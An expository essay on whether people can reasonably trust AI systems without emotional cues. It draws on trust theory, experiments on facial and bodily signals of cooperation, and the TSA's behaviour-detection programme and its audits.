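# Can humans reasonably trust AI systems without the emotional cues that support trust between people?

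## What trust is, and what emotional cues are supposed to contribute

Trust lets people depend on one another without guarantees. They decide whom to trust partly from faces, posture and tone of voice, which seem to show what another person feels and intends. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many tasks that people once did, and most of these systems have no face or voice. Whether anyone can reasonably trust such a system depends partly on how much emotional cues contribute to trust between people.

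Suppose a traveller loses a wallet in an unfamiliar city. A passer-by frowns at the news, leans in to listen, and in a softened voice offers to help with the call to the bank. A text chatbot could offer the same help in much the same words, and its advice may be equally good. But the passer-by's frown, softened voice and leaning in are affective cues, meaning anything perceptible that people take as a sign of another's emotion. The chatbot can supply only one kind of affective cue, words of concern, which take no effort to produce.

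### Trust and reliance

Much of the psychological research on trust starts from a definition from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Someone who trusts therefore stands to lose something. An employee who cooperates with a colleague only because a manager would punish cheating is not trusting the colleague, since the manager has removed most of the risk. Trust also requires more than being able to predict what someone will do. When a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, and this makes them unwilling to bring bad news.

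Trust involves more than reliance. To rely on a person or thing is to act on the expectation that it will do what is needed, with no view about its motives. People rely on alarm clocks in this way and are disappointed when one fails, but a friend who promised a wake-up call and forgot has let them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust from mere reliance by whether it can be betrayed rather than only disappointed, a test it traces to the philosopher Annette Baier. Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires, but many include an expectation about motives, such as goodwill.

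If they are right, a person can rely on an AI system but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it, because it has no goodwill to expect. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review this objection and point out that it does not settle whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust. They seem to. In one study the paper cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and a user may well perceive a chatbot that way, rightly or not. The broad sense of trust, accepting vulnerability because of a positive expectation of what the other will do, covers both people and machines without settling the dispute about motives.

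Trust is an attitude, and it is correct when the party being trusted has the quality of trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues further distinguish actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust and trusting behaviour, because these can differ in practice. In a cross-cultural study they describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts whichever had advised them. Survey answers may therefore be a poor guide to what people do, and neither the answers nor the behaviour shows whether people had good reason to trust the adviser.

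### Cognitive and affective trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposals about what a truster needs to believe about the other party to three perceived qualities: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is wanting to do the truster good apart from any profit in it. Emotional cues seem to bear most directly on benevolence. People can judge skill from results and integrity from kept promises, but goodwill towards one particular person is harder to observe. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship went on and evidence of it accumulated. The passer-by's frown appears to supply some of that evidence within the first minute.

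A second scheme from the same year divides trust itself into two kinds. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals about particular colleagues. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and competence, and McAllister measured it with statements about professionalism, track record and careless work. Affect-based trust rests on mutual care and concern. The statements for it said, for example, that both people would feel a loss if one of them moved to another post, and that the colleague would respond caringly if told about a problem.

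McAllister tied cognition-based and affect-based trust to different evidence. A colleague's record of doing the job and professional credentials can support cognition-based trust. Affect-based trust needs some insight into the colleague's motives, and the best evidence of those is help they choose to give outside their job description and without reward. But until the colleague has shown basic reliability, others may see such help as an attempt to win favour.

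Researchers often divide trust into cognitive and affective kinds, but the usual questionnaire items for affective trust may not measure emotion well. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, asked 31 experts to sort the items of McAllister's questionnaire by content. Across the five affect-based items, only 43% of the ratings were "affective". The figure was 81% for the item about feeling a loss, but about two-thirds of the experts judged the item about talking freely of difficulties to be neither affective nor cognitive. The two kinds of trust are also strongly correlated, at 0.76 in an earlier meta-analysis of work teams that Legood and colleagues cite. They conclude that researchers have mostly been measuring a judgement about the relationship and calling it affect. They would reserve the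 term affect-based trust for trust that rests on emotion or mood.

When the traveller warms to the passer-by, the traveller sees the frown, believes that the passer-by means well, and feels comforted. Everett and colleagues describe affective trust as the more irrational kind. That description fits the feeling but not the belief, which is true or false and can have good or bad evidence behind it. The usual definition of affective trust, as trust based on felt warmth, care and attachment, doesn't separate the belief from the feeling, yet a cue can produce a strong feeling while offering little support for the belief. The feeling can also outlast the reasons for it. McAllister argued that once people decide that a colleague cares about them, they tend to explain away evidence to the contrary.

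### The argument from missing cues

With these terms in hand, the worry about AI becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People ground their trust in one another on affective cues.
2. Those cues are informative because they are hard to fake.
3. AI systems either lack such cues or produce them at will.
4. Therefore trust in an AI system lacks the ground that trust between people usually has.

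Many people would go straight on to say that trust in AI is unreasonable. That does not follow. A bridge without the usual stone piers may still stand on steel ones. To reach the stronger conclusion the argument needs a further premise:

5. Nothing else can supply the ground.

Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. The first is a claim about what people do, so experiments can test it, and it may hold for some kinds of trust but not others. If it is true and the second is false, an AI system without a face lacks cues that people value but that are poor evidence, and the problem lies in how people trust each other. The third premise combines two situations that should be treated separately, because a missing cue gives the user no information, while a manufactured one can create a feeling of trust that has no basis. The fifth premise looks doubtful because McAllister's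 respondents judged their colleagues partly on track record.

### When a cue is evidence

The second premise has a simple mathematical core. A cue is evidence of cooperativeness to the extent that cooperative people show it more often than uncooperative people do. Take an invented population of 100 strangers, of whom 60 would cooperate and 40 would not. Suppose that a certain warm smile appears in 70% of the cooperators and 40% of the others. Then 42 cooperators smile (70% of 60) and so do 16 of the rest (40% of 40). Of the 58 people who smile, 42 are cooperators:

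P(cooperative | smile) = 42 / (42 + 16) ≈ 72%

Seeing a smile raises the probability of cooperation from 60% to about 72%. This is a real but modest gain, since more than a quarter of the people who smile would still let the truster down. Seeing no smile lowers the probability to about 43%, because only 18 of the 42 people who do not smile are cooperators.

If everyone learns to produce the smile at will, it stops being useful evidence. Uncooperative people have good reason to learn it, because looking cooperative gets them picked. All 100 people now smile and 60 of them are cooperators, so the probability that a smiling person is a cooperator is 60%, the same as it was before seeing the smile. The smile looks the same as before and may feel just as warm, but it no longer distinguishes cooperators from everyone else.

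The same reasoning applies to a party that cannot smile at all. In the first population a straight face counted against a stranger, because most cooperators smiled. A text box never smiles, whether the system behind it is dependable or not, so the lack of a smile should move nobody's estimate in either direction. A user who finds a text interface cold and trusts it less for that reason is carrying over a habit from a setting in which coldness meant something. (The starting figure does not carry over either. That 60% of some group of strangers are cooperative says nothing about the dependability of a piece of software.)

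Emotional cues can help people decide whom to trust only if uncooperative people can't easily copy them. An honest signal is a cue that stays informative because people who lack the state it indicates would find it difficult to produce, or would lose something by producing it. For example, a neighbour who borrows a ladder and leaves a passport as security gives up very little if they plan to return the ladder, but a thief would lose the passport. Emotional expressions might work in a similar way because they are difficult to fake. Few people can blush on purpose, for instance. The economist Robert Frank built a theory of emotions as visible commitments on this idea. A related idea is leakage, which means signs of an emotion or intention that a person shows despite trying to hide it, such as a tremor in a liar's voice. Both kinds of cue are informative only to the extent that people can't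 control them, and how much control people have is an empirical question.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured what happened when a cue began to take much less effort to produce, although the cue was a sign of effort, not emotion. The study looked at Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by sending a price and a cover letter. Tailoring a letter to a job post took time, and workers who did it were more likely to get a callback. In April 2023 the platform gave workers on its higher membership plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. Employers could not see who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters lost much of the credit for their effort.

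OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general-purpose model that could also write such letters, a month before the tool appeared, so it is hard to attribute the whole drop to the tool. It hardly matters here which program made the letters easy to write. A more important limit is that the correlation describes how employers reacted and does not directly measure whether a tailored letter had stopped predicting good work.

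The employers' response bears on the fifth premise. As one ground for trust weakened, they relied more on another, and the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. These scores summarise past work on the platform, which no writing tool can produce overnight. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the completion of jobs. Relying more on reputation scores may put newcomers at a disadvantage, however good they are, because they have no record to show.

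### What makes trust reasonable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, because the truster has good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, because the trusted party really is trustworthy. Trust can have one quality without the other. A lender may have good evidence for trusting a borrower who then disappears, or may carelessly hand money to a stranger who happens to be honest. Reasonable trust is the justified kind, proportionate to the evidence and to what is at stake.

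Calibrated trust is a related standard. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches how dependable the trusted party is for the task, so it can be miscalibrated by being too weak or too strong. People aim for calibration by proportioning their trust to the evidence, but someone with misleading evidence can trust reasonably and still be badly calibrated.

Some philosophers think trust is justified only if people can state their evidence for it. Others think it is justified if it comes from a process that reliably gets things right, even if the person can't describe that process. The second view is plausible for body language, because people respond to it without noticing. On this view, a gut feeling about a face can be a good reason to trust someone if such feelings are right often enough. Some philosophers also call trust rational because of the good it does, as when a patient in an emergency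 room stays calmer by trusting the doctors. But the patient's calm is not evidence that the doctors are competent, nor is the comfort someone draws from a chatbot evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy.

How likely cooperation must be before trust is reasonable depends on the stakes. Suppose that accepting a stranger's help saves the traveller $20 worth of trouble if the stranger is cooperative and costs $40 if not. Accepting pays on average only when the probability of cooperation exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 40/60, or about 67%. The traveller should therefore decline at 60% but accept if an informative smile raises the probability to 72%. If the possible loss is $400, because the help involves handing over a bank card, the threshold rises to about 95%, well above the 72% reached after the smile.

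## Strangers who talk for five minutes and then play for money

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy help people cooperate when they could gain by cheating. Suppose two strangers could run a business together, and either could take money from it without getting caught. If both care only about money, each expects the other to steal and they never start. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing makes a better partner, but only if the other person can tell. Frank thought people often can tell, because the emotions that keep someone honest also affect the face, voice and posture.

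*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. Merchants are more likely to get a loan if they sign a contract that penalizes them for not repaying it. On Frank's theory, guilt works like that penalty, and a visible expression takes the place of the signed contract.

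Frank thought that the emotions existed before they served as signals. According to *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021), he held that they first helped people resist temptation for the sake of long-term benefits. They also happened to have visible effects, which other people learned to read, and natural selection then refined these effects for communication. Frank did not expect the signs to be perfect, writing that people who feel an emotion such as sympathy will be "observably different, on the average" from people who don't.

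### Why the signs must be imperfect or costly to read

If cooperators could recognise each other perfectly and without effort, they would deal only with one another. Cheats would be left to deal with other cheats, do worse, and eventually die out. Cheats still exist, so the signs of a cooperator must be unreliable or take some effort to read.

An invented example shows how effort keeps cheats in business. Two cooperators who meet earn $8 each, and two cheats earn $4 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns $12 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Cooperators can spend $2 worth of effort on checking, which always finds them another cooperator, so they end up with $6. Cooperators who don't check take whoever comes along. If a share *h* of the population cooperates, they earn $8*h* on average, so checking is worth the effort only when

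8*h* < 6, or *h* < 75%

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check their partners and earn $6 while cheats earn $4, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 75%, cooperators stop checking and are paired with cheats by chance. Cheats then earn more than cooperators, whose share shrinks. The population settles at about three cooperators to every cheat. Frank's own model also assumed that cooperators pay to recognise each other.

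### Two objections to Frank's theory

The payoffs in this example form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both cheated. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that Frank's theory cannot work for this game. They read Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that rational players can commit to cooperating with others who have made the same commitment. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that nobody can make consistent mathematical sense of this idea.

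Suppose instead that guilt takes $5 off the value of cheating a cooperator. Cheating a cooperator is now worth $7, less than the $8 from cooperating. Against a cheat, cheating still brings $4 and cooperating brings nothing. A player with this much guilt wants to cooperate if the partner will, but not otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can serve as commitments in such games. But guilt has changed the payoffs, so the players no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

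This correction changes little for someone deciding whom to trust, because a player in an assurance game still needs to know what the partner will do. Ross and Dumouchel's view of emotions matters more here. They treat emotions as social signals whose meaning depends on cultural conventions, and reject the view that emotions are inner states. If they are right, an emotional expression may be no harder to fake than any other conventional sign.

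The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West have a separate objection. They think Frank's model has the same weakness as a gene Richard Dawkins imagined, which gives people green beards and makes them help others with green beards. The arrangement is unstable because a mutant who has the beard but does not help will receive help, give none, and have more descendants. Frank's model contained cooperators with one visible sign and cheats with another, but no cheats with the cooperators' sign, and Frank did not explain why there could be none.

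Koliofotis defends Frank with what he calls a red-beard explanation, in which a single emotion causes both the cooperation and the visible sign. A mutant who no longer feels sympathy will therefore no longer look sympathetic either, so the sign stays reliable even if it takes no effort to produce. One might object that evolution could give people separate control over the sign. Koliofotis answers that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the mechanisms behind the sign and the cooperation probably share parts. This is plausible for blushing but much less so for smiling, since people often smile politely without feeling much. Koliofotis acknowledges that experiments are needed to determine whether any particular sign is tied to cooperation.

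### Face to face or by text

In 2012 a team led by the psychologist David DeSteno, which included Frank, published two experiments on this question. For the first, they sorted 86 undergraduates into 43 pairs of strangers. Some pairs sat at a table and talked for five minutes. The others chatted for five minutes by instant messenger from separate rooms, without emoticons. The researchers suggested topics such as holiday plans and did not mention that a game would follow.

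The participants then went to separate rooms, or stayed in them, and played one round of the Give-Some Game. Each player starts with four tokens. A token is worth $1 to a player who keeps it and $2 to the partner if the player gives it away. A player who gives *g* tokens and receives *r* therefore ends up with

(4 − *g*) + 2*r* dollars

Each player gets $8 if both give everything and $4 if both keep everything. If one gives all four tokens and the other gives none, the giver gets nothing and the other gets $12. These payoffs are the same as in the example above, except that players can also give one, two or three tokens. Giving a token costs a player $1 whatever the partner does, so a player interested only in money would give none.

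The players also guessed how many tokens their partners would give, and their average error was about 37% smaller after a face-to-face conversation than after a text chat. The evidence for this is not strong, because a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 20 if the kind of conversation had no effect (p = .05). Players who met face to face also heard each other's voices and probably said more in five minutes than those who typed, so some of the gain in accuracy may not have come from what they saw.

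People who had only read a stranger's typed messages risked about as many tokens, and so as much money, on that stranger as people who had talked face to face. This is some evidence against the first premise of the argument from missing cues, that people base their trust in one another on emotional cues. In this experiment, the lack of a face and voice made people worse at judging whom to trust, but not less trusting overall.

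### Four gestures

Coders watched videos of all 42 face-to-face partners to find out what the partners might have noticed in each other. They logged 12 behaviours, including smiles, nods, looking away and crossing the arms. No behaviour in the final set predicted giving by itself, but four did together: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. People who made these gestures more often gave fewer tokens, and their partners gave them fewer in return. The effect was small. One extra instance of each of the four gestures was associated with giving about 0.15 fewer tokens, or 15 cents. Smiling was not one of the four, although participants smiled about 19 times each in five minutes.

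The researchers chose the four gestures partly from earlier work on body language and partly by looking at which behaviours went with stinginess in these same 42 people. This makes the result hard to interpret, because there are 495 ways to choose four behaviours from 12, and in a small sample some of those sets will predict giving by chance. DeSteno's team recognised the problem and called the experiment exploratory.

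The participants also had no reason to hide anything. To rule out deliberate deception, the researchers did not tell them that a game was coming. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* raises the question of what would have happened if selfish players had known about the game and which gestures to avoid. People can easily avoid crossing their arms, for example. The four gestures may be informative, if at all, only while people have no motive to control them.

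### The same gestures from a robot

People make small movements without noticing, so DeSteno's team tested the gestures with a robot instead of an actor. Nexi is a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with a movable face, neck, arms and hands. One operator in another room supplied its voice, and software copied her head movements to the robot. A second operator controlled its arms and torso. The first operator did not know which gestures the second was using.

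The experiment had 64 participants from the Boston area. Each talked with Nexi for ten minutes and then played the Give-Some Game with it. They did not know that people were controlling it. For 31 of them, Nexi touched its face and hands, crossed its arms and leaned away, one to three times each. For the other 33, it made different conversational gestures, and the researchers kept total movement about the same.

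Participants who saw the four gestures trusted Nexi less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but the gestures did not change how much people liked it. Participants who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. DeSteno's team found no other effect of the gestures on tokens, and the effect through trust was small. Their coefficients imply a reduction of about 0.14 of a token, or 14 cents.

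The researchers took this as confirmation that the four gestures signal trustworthiness. But to be a signal, the gestures have to correlate with a person's intentions, and other people have to respond to them. The robot experiment tested only whether people respond. Nexi had no intentions to reveal, and the researchers assigned its gestures at random, so its crossed arms carried no information about how many tokens it would give. People still adjusted their trust in response to the gestures, just as the smile in the first section still affects observers after everyone has learned to produce it and it has stopped being evidence.

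The experiment doesn't show how this happened. Participants may have thought Nexi had something like a mind, with selfish plans, or they may have responded to the gestures without thinking about it.

### Looking for the gestures in other people

The link between gestures and intentions has to be tested on new people. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) did this in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, with 105 students who talked for ten minutes in groups of three. As in DeSteno's experiment, the students did not know that a game would follow. Each student then decided, for each of the other two members of the group, whether to keep $3 or transfer it to that person, who would receive $6. The researchers coded the gestures in the videos using DeSteno's detailed instructions.

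The four gestures did not predict who kept the money. Students who cooperated with both partners made them about as often as students who cooperated with neither. The gestures also did not affect what students expected their partners to do. Students guessed their partners' decisions correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. Because 66% of the decisions were cooperative, a student who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right about 136 times.

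The guesses were poor partly because students expected others to do what they had done themselves. About 87% of guesses matched the guesser's own decision towards that partner. In one analysis that allowed for this tendency, students were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation. Manson and colleagues suggest that such people can be charming. Strangers who watched a conversation on video did little better than the students. Only viewers of the opposite sex who had not known they would have to guess did clearly better than chance, and the researchers found this pattern only after looking at the data.

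Unlike DeSteno's study, this one used groups of three and an all-or-nothing decision, so it could have missed a relationship that shows up only in small differences in giving. But it had more than twice as many people on video and tested a set of gestures chosen in advance, so it is better evidence on whether these four gestures reveal selfish intentions.

### When players know about the game

Other experiments found that people can predict cooperation after a conversation. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had groups of three strangers talk for 30 minutes. The strangers knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who planned to cheat had a reason to appear cooperative. The players still predicted each other's decisions better than chance.

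Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original study and two earlier repeats. One of the new studies found no accuracy in players' guesses, but the six together gave an odds ratio of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The odds of a player guessing "cooperate" were therefore about twice as high when the partner did cooperate. The results varied considerably between studies, so the average may not describe any one setting well.

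To see what an odds ratio of 2.19 is worth, take the 100 strangers from the first section, of whom 60 would cooperate. Suppose that someone guesses "cooperate" for 70% of the 40 who would not, which is 28 people. The odds ratio then implies the same guess for about 84% of the cooperators, or 50 people:

P(cooperative | guessed cooperative) = 50 / (50 + 28) ≈ 64%

The guess raises the probability of cooperation from 60% to 64%. The traveller who stood to gain $20 and lose $40 needed about 67%, so on these figures a favourable impression would not justify accepting help. The result depends on the assumed 70%. Sparks and colleagues did find that players guessed "cooperate" too often, and a player who guesses it of nearly everyone learns little from the guess.

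Oddly, people seem to do better when their partners have a reason to deceive them. Sparks and colleagues suggest that the quality of the interaction may matter, or that people who don't expect a game pay attention to other things about a stranger. A simpler possibility is that players who know about the game can talk about it. Frank's participants, for example, could make each other unenforceable promises. (Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would cheat, because their partners always believed them.) These experiments show that a conversation helps people judge each other, but not that faces and voices are the reason, since what people say about the game may be just as useful.

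Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which players talked before a prisoner's dilemma and researchers coded their smiles from video. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. Smiles predicted cooperation even when they didn't involve the muscle around the eyes, which is supposed to be harder to control and which psychologists often treat as a sign of a genuine smile. This suggests that being hard to fake is not the only reason smiles are informative. Players who saw their partners smile were not reliably more cooperative in return.

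Frank's theory covers anger as well as guilt, because an angry person may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them too. In another of Reed and DeScioli's experiments, a trained actress demanded a share of a pot of money and threatened to leave both sides with nothing. When she demanded 70%, people offered her more if she looked angry in her video than if she looked neutral. When she demanded an even split, her anger made no difference, because people would have believed the threat anyway. Her angry expression made the larger demand more credible, even though she was acting on the experimenters' instructions.

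### Still faces

People also judge trustworthiness from photographs. Krumhuber (2007) cites work by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov in which people did this from the shape of a face in less than a second. A still photograph leaves out movement, voice and conversation, so if these judgements are accurate, the face itself must contain the information.

People do not seem able to tell from a photograph whether a stranger is trustworthy. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, asked 131 students to decide whether to trust people they saw in photographs, and another 266 to predict how trustworthy such people had been. Both groups had money at stake. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved. Cropping the pictures to show only the face made no difference.

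Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz reviewed a wider range of experiments in *Can we detect cooperators by looking at their face?* (2017) and concluded that people can detect cooperators slightly better than chance after meeting them or watching them on video, but have a harder time with pictures. Together with the results of Sparks and colleagues, this suggests that what little useful information there is comes from what people do and say over several minutes, and that impressions of trustworthiness formed at first glance are based on little evidence.

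### Blushing

Blushing should be the best case for Frank's theory, because a blush after cheating is hard to fake. In *Saved by the Blush*, Dijk, Koenig and colleagues (2011) tested whether blushing restores trust. Their 196 participants played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online with an imaginary opponent, who cooperated in the first and cheated in the second. They then saw a photograph of her reaction, with or without a blush, and decided how much of $10 to entrust to her.

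Participants entrusted more money to the opponent when she blushed, and thought her less likely to cheat again. On a neutral face, the blush raised her trustworthiness rating from 3.6 to 4.2 out of 7. The researchers also tested an expression they had designed to look embarrassed, a suppressed smile with a lowered gaze. It had the opposite effect, and participants thought she was amused at having cheated them. People in an earlier study had thought the same expression looked embarrassed, so its meaning depended on the situation.

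The participants knew that the opponent was imaginary, which limits what the experiment can show about real trust, though they learned only at the end that they would not receive the money. Nobody can blush at will in person, but a blush is easy to add to a picture. The researchers did so with an image-editing program, and people still responded to it.

De Jong, Peters and colleagues (2002) studied real blushes in *Blushing after a moral transgression in a prisoner's dilemma game*. They selected women who strongly preferred to cooperate, seated them in facing pairs for ten rounds of the game, and secretly told one in each pair to cheat in the fourth round. A sensor on the cheek confirmed that the cheaters blushed. But the more blushing their partners saw, the less trustworthy they rated the cheaters (a correlation of −0.45 across 25 pairs).

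The partners may have taken the blush as a sign that the cheating was deliberate. De Jong and colleagues suggest that a blush helps when everyone already knows what happened and why, and does harm when the motive is unclear. Dijk and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the experimenters had ordered the opponent to cheat, but this did not change the effect of the blush. The results of the two studies may instead differ because a real person does other things while blushing, such as looking flustered, that a retouched photograph leaves out.

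De Jong and colleagues also found that the blushes people saw correlated only weakly (0.12) with the blushes the sensor measured, perhaps because skin tone and thickness affect how visible a blush is. The measured blush was unrelated to how trustworthy the partners thought the cheater was. So observers may misjudge the strength of a bodily sign even when nobody can fake it.

Shame is also different from trustworthiness. The women in this experiment blushed because they had cheated as instructed, and they went back to cooperating in the next round, also as instructed. Their blushes may have been honest signs of shame, but a partner could not have used them to predict what would happen next. Neither study measured whether people who blush after choosing to cheat are less likely to cheat again, which is what the partner needs to know.

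## Airport officers who looked for signs of hidden fear

From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed officers at airports across the country to watch passengers' faces and movements for signs that someone was carrying a bomb. Unlike the students who chatted before the Give-Some Game, a person carrying a bomb has a reason to hide something. The programme depended on leakage, such as visible signs of hidden fear.

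### Emotions that escape

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen gave the idea its modern form in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), which described two ways a liar can fail. If a nervous job applicant acts confident but has trembling hands, the hands leak the nervousness itself. If the confidence looks false but the nervousness doesn't show, the interviewer gets what Ekman and Friesen called a deception clue, which reveals that the applicant is hiding something but not what it is.

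Ekman and Friesen predicted that liars would give most away with their legs and feet, less with their hands and least with their faces. They reasoned that people learn to control their faces because others watch and react to them, but hardly anyone reacts to a stranger's feet. However, they also described "micro" facial expressions, so short that observers can barely see them without slow-motion film. Ekman came to think that these could betray a feeling before the person managed to suppress it. In a later experiment, Ekman (1988) and two colleagues had student nurses watch gruesome medical films and pretend to enjoy them. The nurses' smiles more often contained traces of disgust, fear or sadness when they were pretending than when they honestly described a pleasant film.

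The theory covers only lies with something important at stake. Ekman and Friesen thought that lying would be especially hard for a murderer testifying to a jury, because everyone knows the testimony may be false and the jurors can give all their attention to watching. An airport checkpoint looks similar. But a chapter from the National Academies on detecting deception explains that an observer can succeed there only if lying puts people in a different state of mind from telling the truth, that state affects the face, voice or body, and the observer can perceive the effect unaided.

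### What the officers scored

The TSA called its programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Officers worked in pairs, watching passengers queue and chatting briefly with some of them. They looked for clusters of behaviour that suggested stress, fear or deception, and added up points for the behaviours they saw. The TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger.

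The Intercept (2015) obtained the TSA's confidential score sheet. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms were worth one point each, and a cold, penetrating stare was worth two. Rapid blinking and covering the mouth while speaking counted as signs of deception. Officers subtracted two points for a married couple if both were over 55. A former manager of the officers told the Intercept that practically every passenger would show several of the listed behaviours. The TSA replied that no single behaviour was enough to send a passenger to extra screening.

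A passenger who scored enough points got a search and a casual conversation, which together took 13 minutes on average. If the score then passed a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013). By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 SPOT officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. At the 49 airports GAO analysed, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening over two years and called the police on roughly 8,700 of them. The police arrested 365, or 0.6% of the passengers referred for screening. The recorded reasons included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. According to Skift, a travel news site, SPOT's first four and a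 half years led to 1,083 arrests, none of them on terrorism charges.

The lack of terrorism arrests is weak evidence against SPOT, because attackers are so rare that even a perfect programme might have caught none. Arrests on old warrants aren't evidence for it, since they don't confirm that an officer read a hostile intention correctly. The TSA told GAO that other agencies had investigated 50 to 60 referrals for possible links to terrorism, but that it rarely learned the results. Without those results, nobody could find out which signs were reliable.

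### SPOT against random selection

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, commissioned a study that compared SPOT with picking passengers at random. The study, published in 2011, estimated that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a high-risk passenger, depending on what counted as finding one.

GAO found the comparison unfair. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. The scoring also favoured SPOT. If six points brought in the police, a passenger picked for suspicious behaviour might start the interview with four and need only two more, while a randomly chosen passenger would need all six. The police can arrest only people they meet, so SPOT was bound to lead to more arrests. Some officers also did not choose at random. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven",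 and stopped the seventh passenger.

GAO reanalysed the study's data and found that 18 of the 41 behavioural signs were more common among high-risk passengers, but 20 were more common among low-risk passengers. GAO thought the data were too unreliable to show whether any particular sign worked. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

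An officer's judgement may also reflect a passenger's appearance. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the officers' picks with passengers of similar physical appearance. They concluded that profiling explained the original result better than behaviour did.

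Homeland Security objected that most research on lying was done in conditions unlike those at an airport, that GAO had overlooked unpublished studies, and that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies. GAO answered that it had read the studies the department gave it, and that some of the published research covered high-stakes lies, including a police interview with an accused murderer. The distinction between fear and lies did little to support the department's case, because the TSA had written in its own strategic plan that the purpose of the work was to find people who intended harm.

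### The end of the programme

GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had valid evidence. In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and eventually gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), a follow-up with the same title, found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, police presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 contained valid evidence for the signs they were supposed to support, and those three covered eight of the 36 signs.

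The TSA ended the separate programme at about that time, abolished the officers' posts and, as GAO records, moved about 2,660 people into ordinary screening. Screeners trained in the method still used it in 2019, mostly alongside dog teams, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). HSToday, a homeland security magazine, reported that 2,541 of about 43,000 screeners had the training that January.

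GAO concluded that the evidence did not support the signs, but it did not show that none of them work. Even a sign that worked in 2007 might have stopped working since, because anyone planning an attack can now read the leaked list and easily avoid a behavior such as whistling.

### How well people detect lies

Most research on this subject comes from laboratories. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

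To see what such a judgement is worth, take 100 true statements and 100 lies. A typical judge calls 47 of the lies false, along with 39 of the true statements:

P(lie | judged a lie) = 47 / (47 + 39) ≈ 55%

The judge's suspicion raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 55%. Bond and DePaulo point out that this ability to detect lies is about as large as the typical effect in social psychology, so it is real, but it is not much use for deciding about one person. They also found that people judged lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, which counts against the view that the face gives liars away.

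Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. A meta-analysis that GAO cites found no difference in accuracy between police officers or similar professionals and everyone else. Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan thought that a minority are gifted but don't show up in averages, such as police officers who are good at spotting lies about crimes. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo disagreed. They pointed out that short tests produce some high scores by luck, and devised a way to correct for this.

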